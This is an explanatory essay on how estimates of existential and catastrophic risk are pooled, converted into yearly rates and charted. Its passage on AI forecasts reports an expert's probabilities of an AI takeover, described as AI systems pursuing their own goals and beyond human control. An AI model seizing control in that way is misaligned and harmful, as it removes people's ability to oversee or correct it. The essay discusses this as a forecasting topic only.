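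When the same pooling rule is applied to both risks, the estimate for AI is about 6 to 10 times the estimate for nuclear weapons, depending on the rule. Applying different rules can reverse the order. For example, the geometric mean for AI (1 in 18,000) is lower than the arithmetic mean for nuclear weapons (1 in 4,800). Anyone charting several surveys together therefore has to check how the answers to each were pooled.

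The superforecasters' highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. This spread is hard to see on a linear scale, because half the group answered 0.38% or less and those answers clump together at the bottom of the chart. Some of them differ by a larger factor than 1% and 99% do.

Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones. When the deadline was 2030, the same group's answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude, possibly because people who agree that a technology is dangerous can still disagree completely about whether it will exist within eight years.

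### Three intervals that look alike

Many charts have a thin line through each bar or point to mark uncertainty. The line may show how precisely a survey measured its group's median, how much people in the group disagreed, or how unsure one person was. All three are drawn the same way, but their widths can differ by several orders of magnitude.

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on the XPT includes a chart comparing the long-run risk estimates of more and less accurate forecasters. Its error bars are 95% bootstrap intervals for the median. To calculate such an interval, an analyst picks answers at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original group, then records the median of this new set. The analyst does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the medians form the interval.

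These intervals can be surprisingly narrow. One reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noticed that, for extinction from all causes, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only twice the bottom. For the broader groups of experts, the top was three to five times the bottom. Other readers explained that the intervals were for the group's median and did not include each forecaster's own uncertainty.

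The median's interval is narrow because only the answers near the middle affect it. With 88 answers in order, a 95% interval for the median runs roughly from the 35th answer to the 54th. The 34 lowest could all be a million times lower, and the 34 highest could all be 100%, without changing the interval. Forecasters also like round numbers, so many answers near the middle may be identical, which narrows the interval further.

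Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of this interval too, but they would probably disagree with one another just as much. The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of some larger group. It doesn't account for who volunteered or how the organisers worded the question, even though a change in format and examples shifted the public's answers by nearly six orders of magnitude.

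A chart can show disagreement by plotting percentiles of the answers, such as the 5th and 95th, but that range leaves out each respondent's own uncertainty. If every member of a panel answered 1% while privately thinking that anything from 0.01% to 20% would be reasonable, the interval for the median and the range of answers would both have zero width, and a reader might conclude that the panel was sure.

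A chart can show personal doubt only if someone has measured it. For example, Barrett and colleagues calculated a range of 0.02% to 7% a year for the chance of accidental nuclear war. They got this range by varying the inputs to their own model, so it belongs with the third kind of interval even though a computer produced it.

### Can a degree of belief have a range?

Some people object that a range around a degree of belief is meaningless. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either 1% or 9%, and finds the two equally likely. The forecaster's overall probability is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5%. Someone who was sure the chance was 5% would accept the same bets on the event. On this view, the 5% already includes all of the forecaster's doubt, so a range adds nothing.

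The calculation is sound for a single bet. *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* works through it for a coin that might be biased. If every bias is equally plausible at first, and the coin then lands heads three times in a row, biases toward heads become more plausible. Multiplying each possible bias by its new probability and adding up the results reduces the whole distribution to its mean, an 80% chance of heads on the next toss.

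The best reply is that the range shows how far new evidence could move the estimate. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Credal resilience* illustrates this with two coins. A person has tested coin A many times and found it fair, but knows nothing about coin B, so they give each a 50% chance of heads. Each coin then lands heads four times in a row. If coin A had already given 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule would now put its chance of heads at 505/1006, or 50.2%. For coin B, the rule gives 5/6, or 83%. Only the belief about coin A was resilient, which a chart with two equal bars at 50% would not show.

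Low resilience gives a policymaker a reason to pay for more research, because the findings are more likely to change what they should do. Two threats with equal bars might need different responses, such as protection against one and research on the other.

The range also affects the answer when the same unknown probability applies more than once. *Knightian uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* notes that if a coin's bias is unknown, the average probability alone gives the wrong chance that every toss will land heads. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for a coin known to be fair but 1 in 11 for a coin that could equally well have any bias, even though the average probability of heads is one half in both cases.

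*Stats4EA uncertain probabilities* gives a more practical example, in which two friends want to meet and each has the same unknown chance of carrying a disease. In one case that chance is almost certainly near 0% or 100%, and in the other it is probably close to 50%, but the average is 50% in both. In the first case, the friends probably either both have the disease or both don't, so the chance that exactly one is infected and can pass it to the other is only about 8%. In the second, it is about 49%. This difference should matter to the friends, but a single number for each person's risk would not show it.

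Averaging estimates of yearly risk before calculating the expected wait for a disaster makes the wait look too short. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10% a year and another at 0.1%, and exactly one is right, with equal probability. The mean risk is 5.05% a year, which, if constant, gives an average wait of about 20 years. But the first expert's estimate implies an average wait of 10 years and the second's implies 1,000, so the average over both possibilities is 505 years. The 20-year figure ignores the possibility that the risk is low every year.

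A range can also describe the odds at which someone would refuse to bet. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who would bet on an event at odds implying a 1% chance, and against it at odds implying a 10% chance, but would take neither side at odds in between. Refusing can be sensible, because anyone eager to take the other side may know something the person doesn't. The person may still have a single best estimate.

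### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask them separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. There are at least three reasonable numbers for a star:

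| Quantity | Reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One face of six definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | One of the three visible faces has a star | 1/3 |
| Plausibility | Four faces of six could have a star | 4/6 |

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. If the person turned the die over and saw every face, belief and plausibility would be equal.

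For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there won't be one, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is C, its plausibility is 1 − N, and its probability is

p = C / (C + N).

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. The first expert reports no ignorance and gives a catastrophe a plausibility of only 0.25. The second has almost no evidence either way, and gives it a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997. A bar chart of the probabilities would show two bars of the same height, hiding the difference in how much the experts claim to know.

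Groups that give very different probabilities can also partly agree. The sceptics and worriers in the 2023 study of AI risk began with median probabilities of about 0.001 and 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worriers' was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they didn't know. But Lohn made up these triplets to show what is possible, and thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest different levels of belief.

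The formula for p ignores the size of I. If an expert has a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%. Dividing the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would avoid this, but then [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give 49.9% instead of 25%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on how the analyst treats it.

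Pooling is no easier with triplets. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the result depends on the rule used to combine their views. Their agreement that there will be a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, their agreement that there won't be is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

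The same two opening statements can therefore produce a combined belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn admits it is an important shortcoming that there are several rules, which give different and sometimes paradoxical results. People also have less practice giving beliefs and plausibilities than giving probabilities, and both are still attempts to put numbers on something nobody can know.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to the die, because nobody can count the missing evidence about AI the way they can count the die's unseen faces. An expert who puts their ignorance at 0.996 is therefore guessing that number too.

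Some philosophers hold that a person with no evidence should spread their belief over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that such a wide range can make it impossible to learn from experience. Roughly, if every starting belief is allowed, then after any given amount of evidence some will still be close to 0 and others close to 1, so the interval never narrows. Lohn's triplets can narrow as evidence comes in, but a plausibility of 0.997 on its own is of little use to a policymaker, since almost any disaster that nobody has studied would score as high.

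## Turning estimates into timelines

A pooled estimate covers one period, such as the years to 2100. A chart-maker has to decide how the risk is distributed across those years before drawing a curve from the estimate or comparing it with one for a different period. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year.

Let h be the hazard rate, the yearly chance of an event that has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h. The chance of getting through two is (1 − h)², and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The cumulative probability is whatever remains:

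P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Turned round, the formula gives the yearly rate behind a longer estimate:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century becomes 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% a year. In the other direction, 0.1% a year becomes 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5% per century. Simply dividing or multiplying by 100 would give 0.17% and 10%, which is close enough for most charts. This shortcut fails at higher rates. For example, it would convert 1% a year to 100% per century instead of 63%.

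Aird uses this conversion to compare estimates with different horizons. The philosopher John Leslie gave at least a 30% chance of extinction over five centuries. A 30% chance over that period is equivalent to 6.9% per century, which is lower than Ord's 1 in 6. The astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, which converts to a risk of about 0.71% a year. These comparisons hold only if the risk is constant. If Leslie expected most of the danger in the first century, his figure for that century could be well above Ord's.

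### The car-crash claim

In 2016, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction made headlines. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, that a typical person's chance of dying in an extinction event was "more than five times" their chance of dying in a car crash. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, put an American's chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 each year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction during a 78-year life is 7.5%, which is nine times 1 in 120. "More than five times" was therefore a cautious comparison given the 0.1% rate, but that rate was not an estimate of anything.

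The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed in its model that humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. Economists usually give future benefits less weight the further away they are. Stern saw no ethical reason to count people for less because they are born later, but he gave future benefits slightly less weight because humanity might die out before those people were born.

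*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), written by a specialist in risk communication, traces the number's later use. The main text of the 2016 report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page pull-quote called this an "estimate" and added the comparison with car crashes. The Atlantic then based an article on the comparison.

A critic on Tumblr pointed out what Stern had actually done. The Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, then published a correction that linked to the critique. The Atlantic rewrote its article and explained in a note that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as a scholarly estimate. The note gave the assumption as a .01 chance per year, which is ten times too high.

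Such mistakes are not rare. In 2004, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran hypothetical inputs through a model of pandemic influenza, and the media reported the output of 2 to 7.4 million deaths as the agency's prediction. Aird leaves Stern's 0.1% out of the database because Stern did not mean it as an estimate.

Even a well-founded estimate of 0.1% a year would have been hard to project far ahead. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving another 10,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, but this calculation keeps the risk the same every year, even if a danger passes.

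### Rates that change

The XPT asked about three deadlines, so its answers show roughly when participants expected the danger to come. These are the medians for extinction that Hadshar reports in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
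| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives a way to turn such figures into average yearly rates. To reach the end of 2050, humanity has to reach the end of 2030 and then survive 20 more years. Dividing the chance of surviving to 2050 by the chance of surviving to 2030 leaves the chance of surviving the years between. If P₁ and P₂ are the cumulative probabilities at two deadlines n years apart, the average rate between them is

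h = 1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/n).

Counting from the start of 2023, shortly after the tournament ended, gives these rates:

| Cause and group | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| AI, AI experts | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 78,000 |

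A constant rate would misrepresent both groups' forecasts. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI evenly over time would put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.039%, 390 times their actual forecast. After 2050, their rate is nearly five times as high as in the previous two decades, while the experts' rate is about 30% lower.

The yearly rate can fall even if the experts don't expect AI to become safer. Take again the two equally credible experts who put the yearly risk at 10% and 0.1%, for an average of 5.05%. If 50 years then pass without a disaster, the 10% estimate becomes very hard to believe, because the chance of that happening at a 10% yearly risk is only 0.5%. The average falls to about 0.15% a year, although the danger never changed. Calculated from the start, the cumulative probability over a century is about 55%, whereas a constant 5.05% a year would give over 99%. A person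 who is unsure how dangerous AI is should likewise expect to become less worried if decades of advanced AI go by safely.

The superforecasters' yearly rate for AI rises over time for human extinction, but not for the death of at least 10% of humanity. Their median estimates for AI causing that many deaths were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, so the average rate falls from 0.036% a year in 2031–2050 to 0.028% a year afterwards. If the medians are taken literally, the superforecasters expected AI catastrophes to become slightly rarer after 2050 but much more likely to kill everyone.

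Their nuclear forecasts have the same odd feature. The rate of nuclear catastrophe falls by a third after 2050, while the rate of nuclear extinction nearly triples. Larger arsenals could explain this, but so could the difficulty of choosing between probabilities as small as 0.001% and 0.01%.

The medians also come from separate sets of answers, so the difference between two of them may describe nobody's beliefs. Imagine three forecasters:

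| Forecaster | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Added after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| B | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| C | 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| Median of the column | 2% | 5.5% | 1 point |

A curve through the two medians rises by 2 points before 2050 and 3.5 points after it, but two of the three forecasters put most of the risk before 2050. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid this mismatch by calculating each person's rates first and then taking the median of those.

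Clancy found a similar rise and fall for genetically engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. The experts' average rate rises from 0.18% a year before 2030 to 0.35% over the following two decades, then falls to 0.05%. Clancy treats this as weak evidence, because only 14 biosecurity experts took part and most of the changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the medians.

A chart also needs values for the years between the deadlines. In the superforecasters' medians, the risk of extinction from AI is a tenth of the nuclear risk in 2030 and three times as large in 2050, so the two curves cross in between. The forecasters didn't give a date for the crossing, so it depends on how the chart's maker joins the points. Straight lines cross in late 2031 if drawn on an ordinary axis and in the middle of 2044 if drawn on a logarithmic one.

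### Risks that wait for an arrival

A constant rate is a good approximation for asteroids because the number of objects near the Earth hardly changes in a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 per century is therefore about 1 in 100 million in any year. An AI takeover can't happen until someone builds advanced AI, so its hazard rate starts near zero, rises at some unknown date and may later fall.

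Clancy modelled the risk of engineered pandemics as a low annual rate that jumps to a higher one when the technology becomes widely available. A later jump leaves fewer years before 2050, so the new rate has to be higher to give the same total risk. With the experts' forecasts, a jump in 2030 requires a rate of about 0.41% a year afterwards, one in 2037 requires 0.53%, and one in 2045 requires 1.1%. All three fit the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 equally well, so forecasts for a few deadlines can't determine when the jump happens. Clancy chose 2037, partly because much later dates imply implausibly large swings in the rate.

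Changing the assumed arrival date of advanced AI shifts the whole risk curve. Suppose, for example, that advanced AI brings a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe for ten years, until people learn to control it and the risk ends.

| AI arrives at the start of | Risk by end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2046 | 0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2061 | 0% | 0% | 9.6% |

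Three people who each believed a different one of these dates would agree on a chart for 2100, but on a chart for 2050 they would seem to disagree about the danger of AI. Someone who thought the dates equally likely would average the rows and get 1.6%, 4.8% and 9.6%. In practice, an early arrival could also raise the curve, because there would be less time to prepare. In the 2026 expert survey, the median estimate of catastrophe from AI was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

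People also disagree about how long the danger lasts. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave 6% and 7%. The superforecasters thus placed two-thirds of their risk through 2200 after 2100, compared with a seventh for the experts. The question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI, so some of this risk may come from other causes.

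Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have since changed a lot. In 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that this figure assumes nobody slows development.

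Christiano had opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto a week earlier by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover by this definition could leave most people alive.

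According to press reports, Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% over the next year and, if AI companies take no proactive steps, near 50% over three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the first figure, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives both.

A constant 10% a year would give only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk would have to rise to about 25% a year in the second and third years. Some of that increase may come from the added condition about the companies, since it isn't clear that the one-year figure depends on it. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and the 10% and the 1 in 3 rest on the same assumptions, then superintelligence that arrives within the year would have about a 30% chance of taking over before the year ends.

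The three years end in November 2029, before the XPT's first deadline. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 0.02% chance that it would cause human extinction. Much of the gap arises because takeover is different from mass death, AI advanced for four years between the two estimates, and one person's view is being compared with a group's median.

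Christiano's earlier number is also a poor baseline. Aird records that in 2019 Christiano thought failures to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. The estimate had no deadline, and Christiano called it "kind of a random number".

### Combining threats

To get a total for several threats, chart-makers can use the same reasoning as for several years. Humanity avoids catastrophe only if it avoids every one of them. If the threats are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

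1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

or 1 − Π(1 − p), where Π means "multiply together". For small probabilities the result is close to the plain sum.

The eleven estimates in Ord's table combine to 17.8% if the risks are treated as independent and 19.0% if the estimates are added. Ord's stated total, 1 in 6 (16.7%), is closer to the first figure, but the estimates are too rough to show which method Ord used. A factor-of-3 error in a single estimate, which Ord's caption allows for, could change the total by far more than the choice of method.

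Dependence between catastrophes can move the total only within limits. The total can't be higher than the sum of the rows, which it equals if no two catastrophes could happen together. It can't be lower than the largest row, which it equals if the other catastrophes could happen only when that one did. For Ord's table, the limits are 19% and 10%.

Threats often share a cause, such as a war between great powers. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a war, and two other catastrophes each have a 34% chance if it happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Each then has a 10% chance overall. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19% and the chance of both would be 1%. With the war as a common cause, the chance of at least one falls to 17.1%, but the chance of both rises to 2.9%. The chance of both hardly matters for extinction, which can happen only once, but it matters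 a great deal for disasters that leave survivors, because a country coping with one may be unable to cope with another.

One catastrophe can also preclude another, so a high risk of extinction from AI lowers the forecast for later pandemics. The experts' XPT answers imply roughly a 30% chance that, by 2100, extinction from other causes or a transformation of the economy by AI will come first, and Clancy assumes that no engineered pandemics would follow either one. By removing those cases, Clancy raises the experts' forecast for an engineered pandemic by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.6%. The larger number better indicates how dangerous the pathogens would be in a world that otherwise carried on much as before.

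Forecasters in the XPT estimated the total risk separately, so we can compare it with the combined risk from the rows. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from other natural causes. Combined, these come to 0.47%, less than half the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the rows combine to 7.8%, compared with a separate estimate of 9.05%.

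The missing risk could come from threats that have no row, or the gap could come from combining medians. The pathogen figures came from a survey after the tournament because the funders worried that discussing pathogens during it might spread dangerous information.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known picture of approaching catastrophe, but it isn't based on any rates or dates. Its seconds don't stand for any number of years, though a countdown suggests that midnight will come at a particular time. The Clock started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it to 85 seconds on 27 January 2026, the closest it has ever been.

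Until 1973, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the Doomsday Clock after talking to scientists and policy experts. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts now sets it and meets twice a year. The board consults the Bulletin's sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin explains in an FAQ reprinted by Transcend that board members look at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but concentrate on past events and existing trends.

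Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that no formula turns those figures into a time. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, she described asking the experts to put nuance aside and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. The board then has to give one answer for very different problems. Its reasons in 2026 included the approaching end of the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, carbon dioxide at 150% of its preindustrial level, the military use of AI, and research that could lead to "mirror" bacteria. The molecules in these bacteria would be mirror images of natural ones, and the bacteria might evade the defences of other living things.

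The Clock's setting can't sensibly be converted into a probability. Eighty-five seconds is about 20% of the original seven minutes, 0.2% of the twelve hours on a clock face and 0.1% of a day, but none of these fractions measures a risk. If the Clock resembles any quantity on a risk chart, it is the hazard rate, because the board can move the hand back when it thinks the danger has eased, whereas a curve of cumulative probability can flatten but never fall.

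## Drawing the chart and how people read it

A chart of probabilities, unlike the Doomsday Clock, needs a scale, and the choice of scale affects which differences readers notice.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences in probability, so small probabilities are hard to see. If 0% to 100% takes up 10 centimetres, a 1% chance is a bar 1 millimetre high. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would be less than half a millimetre high, and their 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons would be less than a tenth of a millimetre. Most readers would take both for zero, although the first is about five times the second.

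On a logarithmic axis, Ord's table would span nine tenfold steps, from 1 in a billion up to certainty, so each step would take up 1 centimetre of a 9-centimetre axis. Every threat would be visible, but AI (1 in 10) would be only half a centimetre above engineered pandemics (1 in 30), even though the two estimates differ by nearly 7 percentage points, more than 60 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. The same half-centimetre would separate 1 in 10 million from 1 in 30 million, a difference too small to matter for most decisions.

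A linear axis is better for deciding where prevention would achieve most, because it shows absolute differences in risk. By Ord's estimates, halving the risk from AI would remove 5 percentage points, 50 times as much as eliminating the risk from nuclear war. A logarithmic axis is better for comparing forecasters whose estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

Bars are a poor choice on a logarithmic axis, because the axis never reaches zero and the chart-maker has to pick a starting point. If the axis starts at 1 in a billion, the bar for Ord's AI estimate is about 2.7 times as long as the bar for his asteroid estimate. If it starts at 1 in 10 million, the AI bar is six times as long, though neither estimate has changed. Dots avoid this problem because readers judge them by position rather than length.

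A logarithmic axis can't show answers of exactly zero, which some XPT participants gave. A separate strip beside the axis, labelled "zero", would include these answers without replacing them with made-up numbers. At the top of the axis, 90% and 99.9% are almost at the same point, although the chance of escaping the disaster is a hundred times lower at 99.9%. A log-odds axis would separate high probabilities as well as low ones, but few readers have seen one.

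Even ordinary logarithmic graphs confuse many people. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same Covid death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear graph correctly answered a basic question about it, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The scale also changed how worried people were and which policies they preferred. The graphs showed deaths rising over time, so the result applies more directly to cumulative probability curves than to a ranked list of threats.

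### Three charts of global and national threats

A likelihood–severity grid needs two scales and a place for threats that fit on neither. Dominic Walliman, a physicist who makes science videos, drew a popular example in 2020. According to the blog post *The Chart of Doom*, the pandemic had made him wonder what other threats people weren't thinking about. His chart plots dangers, from earthquakes to exploding stars, by likelihood and by how many people they could kill.

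Open Culture's *The Map of Doom* describes two special zones on Walliman's chart. An "already happening" zone at the top, where likelihood is highest, contains Covid-19, climate change and extreme weather. An "impossible to calculate" zone at the bottom contains rogue AI, hostile aliens and the collapse of the vacuum of space.

Putting threats whose likelihood can't be calculated at the bottom of a likelihood axis makes them look improbable. Open Culture's writer, for example, described the threats in that zone as mostly unlikely to occur. But an unknown likelihood could be high or low. In the same year, Ord ranked AI as the most likely of eleven threats to cause an existential catastrophe. Placing the incalculable threats in a panel beside the grid, off the likelihood axis, would have kept "unknown" separate from "unlikely".

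The World Economic Forum used to ask people to rate both the likelihood and the impact of global risks. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, it asked about likelihood only once, when respondents from business, government, universities and civil society chose which of 33 risks was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They then rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

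The Forum received 1,564 responses in August and September 2025 and used the 1,302 that answered at least one question about risk and took at least two minutes to complete. Of these 1,302 respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk.

These were the top five in each severity ranking, as listed in a copy of the World Economic Forum report:

| Rank | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
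| 1 | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather events |
| 2 | Misinformation and disinformation | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse |
| 3 | Societal polarization | Critical change to Earth systems |
| 4 | Extreme weather events | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 5 | State-based armed conflict | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |

In the Forum's ranking, AI is fifth over ten years but isn't among the top ten over two. AI also rose in the XPT ranking as the deadline moved further away, but XPT forecasters were estimating the probability of extinction. The Forum asked respondents how severe a risk's effects would be and left them to decide whether an unlikely disaster should score high or low. Because the Forum used a seven-point scale, someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and someone who expects it to kill everyone could both choose 7. An average of 4 could mean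 that everyone chose 4, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7.

The UK government publishes a more formal grid in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released in July as the public version of a classified assessment. The register is aimed at businesses, voluntary groups and others who prepare for emergencies. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. Officials score each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and panels of experts from inside and outside government review the assessments.

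For every risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they do this so that the government doesn't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. But the rule also excludes most of what an existential risk chart is meant to show. The pandemic scenario assumes up to half the population falls ill, and it has a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and the highest impact score. A pandemic that threatened the survival of humanity would not appear as a separate entry.

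The likelihood bands would separate few of the threats in Ord's table. The table below converts some of Ord's century-long estimates into five-year ones, assuming a constant rate, and gives the score each would receive.

| Threat | Ord's estimate over 100 years | Equivalent over 5 years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.53% | 2 (0.2–1%) |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.17% | 1 (under 0.2%) |
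| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1 (under 0.2%) |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 1 (under 0.2%) |

Engineered pandemics and asteroids get the same score on the register's grid, although Ord's estimates for them differ by a factor of more than 30,000. The top impact score has no upper limit, so it covers both a long national power cut and the end of humanity. The register was not designed for such outcomes, but a chart of existential risk that borrows its grid will hide most of the differences between threats.

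Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of deliberate attacks over two, because attackers' plans change quickly. A flood and a cyberattack that each had a 10% chance of happening in any given year would therefore get different scores. The flood would have a 41% chance over five years and score 5, while the cyberattack would have a 19% chance over two years and score 4. An earlier edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, used separate grids for hazards and threats because their scales were not directly comparable.

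Some risks have no published position on the grid. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, from an earlier edition, says that this risk's position is classified and mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. The 2023 edition instead grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score. With either approach, readers can't compare every threat the government has assessed using the public grid. AI isn't plotted as a separate risk because the government treats it as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a different method.

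### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, set out the best-known objections to such grids, also called risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

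A three-by-three grid can rank threats in the wrong order. Suppose the likelihood axis is divided at 1% and 10%, and the severity axis at 10 million and 100 million deaths. Each threat gets 1, 2 or 3 points on each axis, and its rating is the sum.

| | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.9% (1 point) | 8 billion (3 points) | 4 | 72 million |
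| Threat B | 11% (3 points) | 11 million (2 points) | 5 | 1.2 million |

Expected deaths are the likelihood multiplied by the death toll. Threat A has about 60 times as many expected deaths as Threat B but gets a lower score. Multiplying the points instead of adding them makes the error worse, because A then scores 3 and B scores 6.

Part of the problem is the open-ended top row. It starts at 100 million deaths, so a disaster 80 times as deadly gets the same severity score. Adding a fourth row for disasters that kill more than a billion people would raise A's score to 5, the same as B's. A would no longer rank below B, but two very different threats would have equal scores.

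Adding points makes sense if each point stands for the same multiple on both axes, because the logarithm of expected deaths is the sum of the logarithms of likelihood and death toll. The remaining error comes from rounding. If each band covers a factor of ten, two threats in the same band can differ almost tenfold on each axis, so threats with the same total score can differ almost a hundredfold in expected deaths. A threat that scores one point lower than another can still have almost ten times the expected deaths.

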